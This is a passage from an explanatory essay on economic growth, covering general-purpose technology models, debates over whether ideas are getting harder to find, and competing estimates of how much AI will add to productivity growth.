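*S* is the share of the potential improvement that the technology has delivered. By this formula, a technology delivers a tenth of its improvement in 69 years, half in 100 years and nine-tenths in about 131 years.

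In the simulated economy, a new technology arrived every 35 years on average. The long-term trend growth rate was 1.9 per cent a year, but growth kept fluctuating around the trend and showed no sign of converging to it. This differs from steady growth in most textbook models, where growth settles at a constant rate until something disturbs it. Growth in this model has no constant rate to settle at, because every new technology changes how productive each kind of research is.

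Carlaw and Lipsey (2011), in *Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies*, state that the 35-year average applies within each class. With three classes, the economy gets a new technology about every 12 years. By the arithmetic above, each one has to raise output by only about 25 per cent, rather than double it, to give 1.9 per cent growth.

The long S-curves also mean that technologies in Carlaw and Lipsey's simulation seldom run out before their successors arrive. At the age of 35, a technology has delivered only about 1 per cent of its improvement, and most technologies face a competitor while nearly all their potential is still unused. In Jones's account, new technologies replace ones that have been largely used up. The two accounts produce similar growth rates, but if a new technology arrives late, growth soon slows in Jones's account, whereas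 existing technologies in the simulation still have a lot of improvement left to deliver.

The reserve can run out, as Carlaw and Lipsey's 2011 paper shows with an experiment on research funding. A government spends 3.78 per cent of GDP on research and can divide the money between pure and applied work. If it moves all the money to applied research, growth rises at first because researchers have plenty of existing technologies to exploit. But without pure research, no new general-purpose technologies arrive. After about 50 periods, income falls behind that of an economy with an even split, and growth eventually falls to zero. In the long run, this is the worst of the three policies the paper compares, worse even than spending all the money on pure research.

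This experiment is a version of Jones's counterfactual, run in a model. It shows that his claim is coherent, because growth in the model can be steady with a succession of technologies and die away without one. It can't show that the American economy works this way, because Carlaw and Lipsey built diminishing returns into the model.

Simulated output from their model has no tendency to settle on a balanced growth path, yet in a separate study they found that it typically passes a standard test for stationarity, which is supposed to detect such a tendency. If a series can pass without that tendency, a test result like Papell and Prodan's for American GDP would be weaker evidence that growth will return to its old path after a shock.

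### Must a new technology cause a slowdown or a surge?

Helpman and Trajtenberg's cycle led many economists to treat a slowdown followed by a surge as a mark of any general-purpose technology. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou looked for the surge after electrification, found only modest productivity gains, and concluded in 2014 that the whole theory was of doubtful use.

Bekar and colleagues reply that the theory does not predict a slowdown or a surge. The early models predicted them because their creators wanted to explain the weak productivity growth of the 1980s, when computers were spreading quickly. To get that result, the models assumed that only one general-purpose technology exists at a time, so the economy's performance closely follows that technology's life cycle. They also assumed that everybody recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its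 whole life. Neither assumption is realistic. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some textile mills were switching to electricity while most ran on steam and quite a few still used water wheels.

When Carlaw and Lipsey dropped these assumptions, the regular pattern disappeared. In many runs of their 2011 model, the arrival of a technology had no consistent link to changes in output or productivity growth. Usually, some technologies were just starting while others were at their peak or fading, and their effects cancelled out. Growth could still visibly slow or surge if several technologies arrived together or went through the same stage at the same time, or if one was much more powerful than the rest, as Bekar and colleagues think electricity probably was.

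They add that technologies differ in how much the rest of the economy has to change to accommodate them. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors, but shops, hospitals and observatories adopted lasers without much disruption, even though lasers made many new things possible. Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology and see no slowdown or surge clearly linked to it. They say the same of railways, iron steamships and biotechnology.

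The evidence on information technology is mixed. Fulvio Castellacci found that industries close to the production and use of computers got a productivity boost, while industries tied to older mass production slowed down. This fits the idea that the effects partly cancel out, but it does not fit the early models well, because they predict a slowdown and then a surge across the whole economy.

A technology can keep growth going without ever causing a surge. Bekar and colleagues explain this with the return on capital. If firms keep adding machines of the same kinds, each extra machine adds less output than the last, and investment eventually stops being worthwhile. A new technology raises the output that an extra machine can add. If firms invest at just the right pace, this offsets the effect of having more machines, and the return on capital stays constant. Growth looks steady in the statistics,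 but without the technology the return would have fallen. Jones similarly compares actual growth with counterfactual growth.

Bekar and colleagues argue persuasively that a slowdown is not inevitable. But if a general-purpose technology can lead to a slowdown, a surge or neither, total output alone is a poor test of whether a particular technology mattered. They accept this and want researchers to identify the technologies by their characteristics instead, such as how many other inventions depend on them. Steady growth is therefore compatible with a succession of great technologies, but thousands of small improvements in unrelated fields would also produce it.

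A slow start for AI would likewise be weak evidence of how large its effect will eventually be, and would not by itself be a reason to expect a surge later.

### When knowledge brings the next technology sooner

In Carlaw and Lipsey's models, the expected gap between technologies never changes. Schaefer and colleagues objected that the historical gaps have become much shorter. On the long list, thousands of years separate some of the earliest entries, while four technologies appear in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth. Schaefer and colleagues also noted that great inventions rely on older ones. Gutenberg's press combined the wine press with paper and the stamps that jewellers used to mark their products.

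They therefore made the chance of a new general-purpose technology depend on how much knowledge people have already accumulated. The number of arrivals in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting events that occur at random, with a mean of

λ(*t*) = φ*B*(*n*, *t* − 1).

*B* is the previous year's level of the current technology, number *n* in the sequence. It measures how much the technology helps researchers trying to improve products, and it rises as they gain applied knowledge. φ is a constant, which Schaefer and colleagues set at 0.0045. If *B* stayed at 5, λ would be 0.0225 and the average wait for the next technology would be 1/0.0225, or about 44 years. If *B* stayed at 20, the average wait would be about 11 years.

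The full loop has several steps:

1. A higher *B* makes each attempt to improve a product more likely to succeed.
2. More successes mean better products, faster growth and more applied knowledge.
3. More knowledge raises *B*, at first slowly and then faster, along an S-curve.
4. A higher *B* raises the chance that the next general-purpose technology arrives.
5. The new technology starts with little experience behind it. If its *B* is below that of its mature predecessor, growth drops and so does the chance of another arrival, until researchers have learned to use it.

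Even in a model with one technology at a time, growth does not always drop in the fifth step. It depends on how developed the economy is. In a typical run, the first new technology takes more than 40 years to arrive. By then there is much more knowledge than at the start, so the new technology begins at a higher level than the old one and growth rises immediately. Later, when the old technology has reached a high level, a new one usually slows growth temporarily.

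Schaefer and colleagues calibrated the model to the years 1809 to 2008. They chose parameters to produce about 11 arrivals in those 200 years, the number on the list, and growth that ended up near 2.9 per cent, which they took as the average for the rich countries of the OECD. That figure is for total output, although the model's population is fixed.

Across 1,000 runs of the model, the average matched the target of about 11 technologies, but individual runs produced anywhere from 4 to 24. Every run used the same parameters, so the differences were due entirely to chance. The spread is about what one would get without feedback. If technologies arrived completely at random with a fixed average of 11, a thousand runs would typically range from about 2 to about 23. Feedback from knowledge makes technologies arrive more often over time, but it does little to make their timing more regular.

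In the typical run, the growth rate moves in cycles but rises over the two centuries. It cannot rise forever, because growth in the model equals the probability of research success multiplied by the gain from each success. A probability cannot exceed one, so growth can never exceed the gain, which is about 3.35 per cent a year with the chosen parameters, however many technologies arrive. The model can therefore describe an acceleration from near-stagnation to modern growth rates, but its design rules out explosive growth.

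A rough calculation suggests that the more frequent arrival of general-purpose technologies could explain why growth accelerated. DeLong's estimates put growth in world output per person at about 1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century and 2 per cent in the twentieth. Divided equally among the technologies listed for each century, four in the nineteenth and seven in the twentieth, this growth works out to a gain of 28 per cent per technology in the nineteenth century and 33 per cent in the twentieth. These gains are similar, so the faster growth comes mostly from the shorter gaps between technologies. The result depends heavily on the list, whose compilers may have found it easier to recognise recent inventions as important. The list also gives lean production, a method of running factories with little waste and small inventories, the same weight as electricity.

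### What would keep the rate constant

In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, a succession of technologies produces growth around a steady trend, while in Schaefer and colleagues' model it produces rising growth. Each model matches the facts its creators chose to match. Carlaw and Lipsey took the average growth of American and Canadian income since 1870, a little under 2 per cent in both countries, and chose parameters that gave growth between 1.5 and 2 per cent. Their trend of 1.9 per cent is therefore a successful calibration, not a prediction. They acknowledge that reproducing the main facts about growth is "not a strong test for a model as flexible as ours".

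Their model also assumes something close to the equal percentages in the table of incomes. Knowledge has constant returns, so doubling the productivity of the general-purpose technologies doubles the output of applied research from the same resources. Doubling the stock of applied knowledge then doubles the output of pure research, which determines the potential of the next technologies. The gains therefore keep pace with the size of the economy. If each doubling led to less than a doubling at the next stage, growth would eventually fade, because the supply of land and labour is fixed. Semi-endogenous growth theory instead assumes that ideas get harder to find, so sustained growth depends on increasing research effort.

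Timing is just as much of a problem. If technologies arrive at random every 35 years on average, about 12 per cent of 75-year periods will have no arrivals, while others will have four or five. S-curves spread the effect of each arrival over several decades, but only very long ones could fill a 75-year gap.

Gordon's growth rates for American income per person in three periods of about fifty years typically differ from their average by about 17 per cent. If technologies arrive independently and at random, the number in a given period typically differs from its average by one divided by the square root of that average. Keeping the variation down to 17 per cent would therefore take around 33 equally important technologies every fifty years. S-curves as long as Carlaw and Lipsey's would roughly halve that number, because they spread each technology's effect over more than one period. It would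 still be far higher than on the long list, which has nine technologies for the whole 150 years. Three periods are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

If general-purpose technologies drove American growth, their average size and frequency alone can't explain why it was so steady. America may have been lucky. Or the famous technologies may be only the most visible part of a much larger flow of inventions, whose ups and downs average out. Arrivals may also depend on one another, if inventors and investors look harder for something new once an old technology stops being profitable. In the model by Schaefer and colleagues, a mature technology similarly makes the next arrival more likely, but the effect is too weak to prevent very different histories in their simulation.

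These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If steady growth was luck, the past rate is a poor guide to the next fifty years, even if AI turns out to be as important as electricity. If it came from a large flow of inventions, growth would fall only a little if AI disappointed, and AI's effect would have to be very large compared with that of all the other inventions combined to change the growth rate permanently. If new technologies arrive when old ones fade, the timing of AI is less of a coincidence, but the size of its effect is still unknown.

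## Would growth have slowed without each new technology?

Jones's explanation assumes that growth would have slowed if new technologies had not kept arriving. There is good evidence that individual technologies run out of easy improvements. It is much harder to show that American growth depended on the technologies that followed, partly because a rival theory attributes the steady growth to expanding research, regardless of when major inventions arrived.

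### How technologies mature

Engineers call a technology mature when further gains in its performance become very expensive. Vernon Ruttan's *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008) applies this standard to several industries. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers reached maturity with the Douglas DC-3 of 1935. Jet engines made further gains possible, but jet aircraft had also matured by the time of the Boeing 747 in 1969. Coal-fired power stations matured around 1960, when boilers could not withstand any more heat and pressure.

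The history of sugarcane breeding resembles, on a small scale, the pattern Jones describes. Ruttan describes a study by Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev, who traced three cycles of new varieties beginning in the mid-nineteenth century. Within each cycle, breeders had to work harder for each further increase in yield. Twice, advances in biology gave them a new way to breed cane, and another cycle began.

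Ruttan expected growth across the whole economy to slow if new general-purpose technologies stopped coming, and he did not think they would arrive automatically. Most of the twentieth century's general-purpose technologies had needed decades of public money, often from the military, because private investors rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return. He doubted that this support would continue, and predicted that productivity would grow more slowly in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s, as it has so far.

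In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Robert Gordon argued that many of the great improvements could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly got faster since the late 1950s. Houses that were freezing in winter and stifling in summer became comfortable all year. A better air conditioner can save electricity, but it can't add as much comfort as the first one did. He concluded that the inventions that drove growth up to 1970 were exceptional and that later ones are too small to replace them.

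Gordon's examples are convincing, but they don't show that the supply of such changes has run out. Nobody in 1870 could have predicted antibiotics or the internet. He does show that a successor usually has to meet a different need, and people may care less about that need than they did about heat, clean water and light.

### Growth per unit of research

Economists test for exhaustion across the whole economy with a simple equation:

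growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

Research productivity here means growth divided by research effort, so growth equals research productivity times research effort by definition. If 100,000 researchers once produced 2 per cent growth and the same growth now takes a million, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research effort and growth for many products, industries and firms. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They measured growth in whatever the research was meant to improve.

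Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This growth rate, 35 per cent a year, stayed about the same from 1971 to 2014. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by about 7 per cent a year. Similarly, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold.

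These cases only show that particular technologies get harder to improve, which Jones's argument already assumes. If new fields kept opening, research productivity could fall in every existing field without falling in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined aggregate figures. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but TFP growth has not risen. They calculate that research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41, and that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Jones calls this the "Red Queen" theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

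The aggregate result also implies that new technologies did not fully make up for the fading of earlier ones. If they had, the number of researchers in the 1930s would have been enough to keep growth going, but it took more than twenty times as many.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

Whether research productivity has fallen depends on what counts as one idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows this with transistors. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues changed units between cases, using percentage growth for crops but years of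 life saved for medicine, because life expectancy had risen by steady amounts. If the unit is chosen so that past progress looks constant, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

The criticism is fair about the word "ideas". Bloom and colleagues themselves wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. But that question is the relevant one here, because the fact to explain is growth of 2 per cent a year rather than growth by a fixed number of dollars a year.

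A second criticism, harder to answer, is that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from productivity growth, and productivity growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research. If seed companies breed excellent varieties and farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate even though the breeders' research is going as well as ever.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. Its data link patents to the records of all private-sector American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as in the earlier study. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. They fell only among publicly listed companies, the group that many earlier studies had relied on. Even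 those companies produced more breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

Patents also remained linked to growth. In the late 1970s, when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker typically grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, size and age, declined from the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* adds evidence that productive firms now take market share from weaker ones less readily.

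The size of the patent stock can explain at most part of the disagreement between the two studies. A hundred new patents add 10 per cent to a stock of 1,000 but only 1 per cent to a stock of 10,000, so patents per dollar could hold steady while growth per dollar fell. But Fort and colleagues also find that the national stock of patents has been growing faster. The disagreement may come from relying on patents, since they cover only some ideas and companies take them out for many reasons. The new data also start in 1977, so they can't explain the earlier fall in research productivity. For the recent slowdown, though, weak competition and slow diffusion are now serious alternatives to exhaustion. If they are the cause, growth could stay slow even if a new technology arrived on time.

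### Steady growth from rising research effort

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones proposed in 1995, explains the American record by the growth of research itself. Its central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ *A*^φ.

*A* is the stock of ideas, which in the simplest version is proportional to income per person, and *R* is research effort. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and is positive if old ideas help researchers and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. In Paul Romer's earlier model φ was one, which implies that adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate. The theory takes φ to be below one because research effort rose so much and the growth rate did not.

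Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ).

For *g* to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)*g*. Setting the two equal gives

*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ).

Suppose that λ is 1, φ is −1 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. Growth is then 4 / 2, or 2 per cent a year, and this result does not depend on any particular invention. Income doubles every 35 years, and research effort roughly quadruples in the same time.

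If growth in research effort then drops to 1 per cent a year, income growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent, but slowly. Solving the equation year by year gives growth of 1.2 per cent after 25 years and 0.9 per cent after 50, because the existing research workforce goes on producing ideas. This slow response also smooths out booms and lulls in research, and it explains a steady record of growth more easily than a few large inventions arriving at random could.

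Rising education also helped, by making workers more productive and enabling more people to do research. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones attributed about 80 per cent of recent American growth to rising schooling and a rising share of people in research, and less than 20 per cent to population growth. Schooling and the share of people in research cannot rise indefinitely, because years of schooling have a practical limit and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the very long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, unless AI systems also do research.

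For this reason, the theory predicts a slowdown even if great inventions keep coming. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that earlier estimates overstated this slowdown. They find that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people went into research first, later recruits were less productive on average, which would explain some of the fall in research productivity without a shortage of ideas.

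Ekerdt and Wu found that people who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. In their model, researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mostly because many more people went to college. This part of the decline should end when the research share stops rising. Allowing for it raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, or by 0.5 percentage points in Jones's 1995 model. Those two figures imply a rise from about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent, still well short of 2 per cent.

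In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts about 75 per cent probability on semi-endogenous theory explaining recent steady growth. Many competing models produce a constant rate only if some parameter, such as φ in Romer's model, has one exact value, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Semi-endogenous theory has a similar weakness because it needs research effort to grow at a constant rate, but people can measure that effort. Davidson also notes that population growth will probably slow a good deal this century, and income growth would slow with it.

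### Where the two accounts differ

Jones accepts both explanations, and they are reasonably compatible. A new general-purpose technology could give researchers a field in which discoveries are easy again, and a growing research workforce could then work through each field faster than the last. φ would describe the average outcome over many technologies, some nearly exhausted and others new. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them. It concludes that the second effect has usually been stronger, since growth has accelerated over the centuries.

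The accounts give different predictions if research effort keeps growing without new general-purpose technologies, or the reverse. If research effort grows at 4 per cent a year but no new general-purpose technology appears, growth stays at 2 per cent in the semi-endogenous equation. In the earlier example of overlapping S-curves, it falls from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent in about 17 years. If research effort stagnates while large technologies keep arriving, only the semi-endogenous equation predicts a decline.

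The years after 1973 offer a rough test. Growth in American output per hour fell by about half within a few years, while the research workforce kept growing. The simple equation cannot produce such a sudden fall, even if growth in research effort also slowed. The end of the gains from electricity and the combustion engine better explains the timing. The boom of 1995 to 2004 also looks more like the effect of one technology than of gradually rising research effort. So large technologies probably explain some of the waves in productivity, while rising research effort probably explains some of the steady growth beneath them.

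### What single technologies contributed

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much one technology added to growth. They take the equipment that embodies the technology and multiply the growth in its amount per hour of work by its share of national income. They then add the productivity gains of the industry that makes the equipment, weighted by that industry's size.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts did this for British steam power, including railways and steamships, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who worked at the Federal Reserve, made the best-known estimates for American information technology. The figures below come from their update with David Byrne, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013).

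| Technology | Period | Addition to yearly growth in labour productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Steam had almost no measurable effect until sixty years after James Watt's patent of 1769. Its contributions over 150 years add up to a gain of about 29 per cent. Information technology added a little over 40 per cent in less than four decades. If nine equally important technologies had produced all American growth since 1870, each would have had to add about that much.

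Oliner, Sichel and Byrne estimate that American labour productivity grew about 1.6 per cent a year in both the first and the last of the three computer periods. Subtracting information technology's contribution leaves 0.8 per cent in the first and 0.9 per cent in the last. This is some of the most direct evidence for Jones's claim that growth would have been well below 2 per cent without the newest technology.

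Subtracting the contribution of computers may overstate how much growth would have slowed without them, because firms would have spent some of the money on other machines and some of the engineers would have invented something else. It may also understate the loss, because growth accounting attributes to a technology only the gains from its own equipment and from the industry that makes it. If computers helped chemists find a new drug, the gain appears in the productivity of the drug industry. The method therefore leaves follow-on inventions out of a technology's contribution, although they matter most to the theory.

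In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the same freight in the United States in 1890 without railways, using rivers, wagons and canals, including some canals that nobody had built. He put the loss at less than 5 per cent of national output, or under three years' growth in income per person at the time, although nearly everyone who wrote about the period had considered railways indispensable. His method takes the rest of the economy as given, so it misses any factories or inventions that existed only because transport was cheap.

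Later, Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much growth would have been lost if automation had stopped in 1950, but their estimate covers machines of every kind rather than a single technology.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Without an estimate of what growth would have been otherwise, the claim that the next technology arrived just in time fits any record of steady growth. It can also be made to fit unsteady growth, by saying that the new technology was late or too small when growth fell and unusually large when growth rose.

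Semi-endogenous theory has a milder version of this problem. Fort and colleagues point out that its users can always match the data by choosing a different value of φ for each period or industry. With λ at 1, annual growth of 7 per cent in chip research and 35 per cent in chip density implies a φ of about 0.8, while Bloom and colleagues estimate a φ of around −2 for the whole economy. But economists measure research effort separately from growth, so evidence could still contradict the theory. If research effort stagnated for fifty years and growth did not fall, few people would still believe it.

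A similar test of the succession would require fixing the list of technologies, their dates and their sizes before looking at the growth figures. Many historians doubt that anyone can do this. Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* reports the economic historian Alexander Field's complaint that the criteria for a general-purpose technology are vague and that economists keep discovering more of them. Paul David and Gavin Wright, who were sympathetic to the concept, worried in 1999 that it "may be getting out of hand".

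Even steam, which is on everyone's list, is hard to define as a single technology. Nuvolari calculates that steam engines made up only about 3 per cent of the capital in British mining and manufacturing in 1800 and 10 per cent in 1870. In 1870, mining, textiles and metalworking still had nearly nine-tenths of industrial steam power. The technology also changed fundamentally. High-pressure engines, introduced at the start of the nineteenth century, relied on different engineering knowledge from Watt's, and improvements made for ships or mines often did not work in factories. One can therefore count steam as one technology that lasted more than a century or as several shorter ones, and the choice changes both how big each new technology is and how long it takes for the next to arrive. Crafts and Terence Mills, who had tried to explain British growth by the spread of steam, concluded that basing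 an account of the nineteenth century mainly on it was "surely misconceived".

Nuvolari prefers to explain eras by groups of technologies that developed together, such as coal, iron, steam engines and machine tools. Bekar and his co-authors reply that a general-purpose technology does not have to dominate an era, so a long list of them is not a problem, and steam can be on it despite making up only a tenth of the capital stock.

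That answers the historians' objection to the concept, but it makes Jones's counterfactual harder to establish. Many technologies overlapped, so the growth record can't show which of them the economy needed to keep growing at 2 per cent.

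## What growth should follow if AI is one more technology in the line?

Suppose that older technologies are contributing less to growth and that, without AI, American income per person would grow by only 1 per cent a year. If AI adds 1 percentage point, growth stays at its 2 per cent trend. If it adds only 0.1 points, growth is 1.1 per cent, which is below the trend. If it adds 2 points, growth rises to 3 per cent, which is a structural break if it lasts.

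With a different counterfactual, the same contributions lead to different outcomes:

| AI adds each year | Growth would be 1% without AI | Growth would be 1.5% without AI | Growth would be 2% without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.1%, shortfall | 1.6%, shortfall | 2.1%, continued trend |
| 1 point | 2.0%, continued trend | 2.5%, break if it lasts | 3.0%, break if it lasts |
| 2 points | 3.0%, break if it lasts | 3.5%, break if it lasts | 4.0%, break if it lasts |

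The growth accounts for computers give a rough idea of which column applies. American labour productivity grew about 1.6 per cent a year from 2004 to 2012, or 0.9 per cent after subtracting the contribution of information technology. Growth without AI should be near 1.6 per cent if that contribution continues, and closer to 0.9 per cent if it fades and nothing but AI replaces it.

### One formula, two answers

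The best-known low estimate of AI's contribution to growth comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got an estimate ten times as large.

The formula treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If tasks that make up 10 per cent of GDP become 5 per cent cheaper, for example, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent. For AI, the calculation has four inputs:

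TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI is profitable × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of the costs.

A task is exposed if AI could substantially reduce the time it takes. The last input is there because AI saves labour in this calculation, and labour is only part of what a task costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two teams' numbers side by side:

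| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Spread over ten years, the gain is 0.07 percentage points a year in Acemoglu's estimate and 0.68 in Aghion and Bunel's. The gap is so large because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and the differences multiply. Raising exposure alone to 60 per cent would have brought Acemoglu's estimate to only 0.2 points a year.

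These estimates are for gains in TFP, while the opening example is about income. If firms invest enough for capital to keep up with output, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labour's share of income, which makes it about one and a half times as fast as TFP growth. Acemoglu's estimate then becomes 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's becomes 1 point. If growth without AI would be 1 per cent, Acemoglu's estimate raises it to only 1.1 per cent, which is below trend, while Aghion and Bunel's raises it to 2 per cent, which continues the trend.

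Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities each occupation requires, which classed about 60 per cent of American work as exposed. Their estimates of the savings come from trials with programmers, analysts and customer service staff, whose work suits AI unusually well, so applying a 40 per cent saving to 60 per cent of the economy is probably too generous, at least for the AI of 2024.

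Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in that share of the visual tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for the next ten years assumes that AI will not get any cheaper. The profitable share would reach about 50 per cent in ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, as computing costs had been, and 80 per cent if they halved every year. They get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, and Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

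### Which inputs are out of date?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses newer numbers in a similar formula. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and its second author, Charles Jones, proposed the argument about successive technologies.

Acemoglu's exposure figure is now the most outdated of his estimates. It was meant to cover what AI could do over a decade. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for tasks that make up 14 per cent of all work. The 14 per cent figure is conservative, because it gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists and leaves out tasks with little use. Korinek and colleagues treat 20 per cent as the low end for 2030. They assume AI could eventually affect all cognitive work, which occupies 62 per cent of American workers.

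Acemoglu's 27 per cent figure for savings is also out of date. It is the average of two early trials in which a chatbot helped a worker. Field trials and evidence from leading firms now suggest that AI raises productivity by 35 to 57 per cent when someone uses it for a suitable task. AI also increasingly does the whole task. About three-quarters of businesses' use of Claude through their own software looks like delegation rather than assistance.

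But AI use has not exceeded the 23 per cent that Acemoglu estimated would be profitable. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI did only about 10 per cent of the work in the tasks it affected. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, most of them for few tasks. If firms are slow to change, Acemoglu may be close to right about use even if he was wrong to assume constant costs.

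Multiplying the mid-2026 numbers (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, where 0.30 is the logarithm of a 35 per cent productivity gain) gives a TFP gain of 0.25 per cent since 2024. With the higher productivity gain of 57 per cent, the TFP gain is 0.38 per cent. AI would then have delivered between two-fifths and three-fifths of Acemoglu's ten-year total in about two and a half years. These results are calculated from estimated inputs, and nobody has measured such a gain directly. Acemoglu has not raised his forecast. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put his forecast at about 0.55 per cent over the next decade.

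Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030 and do not say which is most likely. In the modest one, AI affects 20 per cent of tasks and does 20 per cent of the work in them, and GDP is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial one, AI affects 30 per cent of tasks and does 40 per cent of the work in them, and GDP is 8.3 per cent higher. Spread over six years, these gains add about 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points to annual GDP growth. They exceed the gains in total factor productivity because firms also buy more equipment to do the automated work. In the third scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, far above the growth that followed any earlier general-purpose technology.

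Growth in these scenarios depends heavily on how fast output per worker would grow without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume 1.67 per cent a year. Modest change from AI then gives about 1.9 per cent, so even a somewhat disappointing AI would keep growth close to its old trend. If growth without AI were 1 per cent, modest change would give 1.3 per cent and substantial change 2.3 per cent.

All versions of the formula describe a level effect. Aghion and Bunel say that the extra growth in their estimate, which leaves out AI's effect on research, would stop once the whole economy had adopted AI. Their estimate of 1 extra percentage point of growth a year would make people about 10 per cent richer after a decade. If nine equally important technologies produced American growth since 1870, each had to raise income per person by about 40 per cent. AI would need to add 1 point a year for 34 years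 to match one of them.

### The pessimists' case

The saving may be the formula's weakest input, because trials usually measure how much faster people produce something, but someone may still have to check it. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax" and argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that computers avoided most of it. A spreadsheet can spread a bad number through a whole budget, but it does the sums correctly. An AI model can produce a convincing legal citation for a case that doesn't exist. In 2026, the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion with such citations, which opposing lawyers found.

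Suppose a memo takes a lawyer ten hours to write. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour getting a draft and three hours checking it, which saves six hours. But if checking means reconstructing the whole argument, it may take nine hours, and the saving disappears. The lawyer also still needs the same expertise. Frey worries that firms will hire fewer juniors because AI can write first drafts, and later have too few people able to check those drafts.

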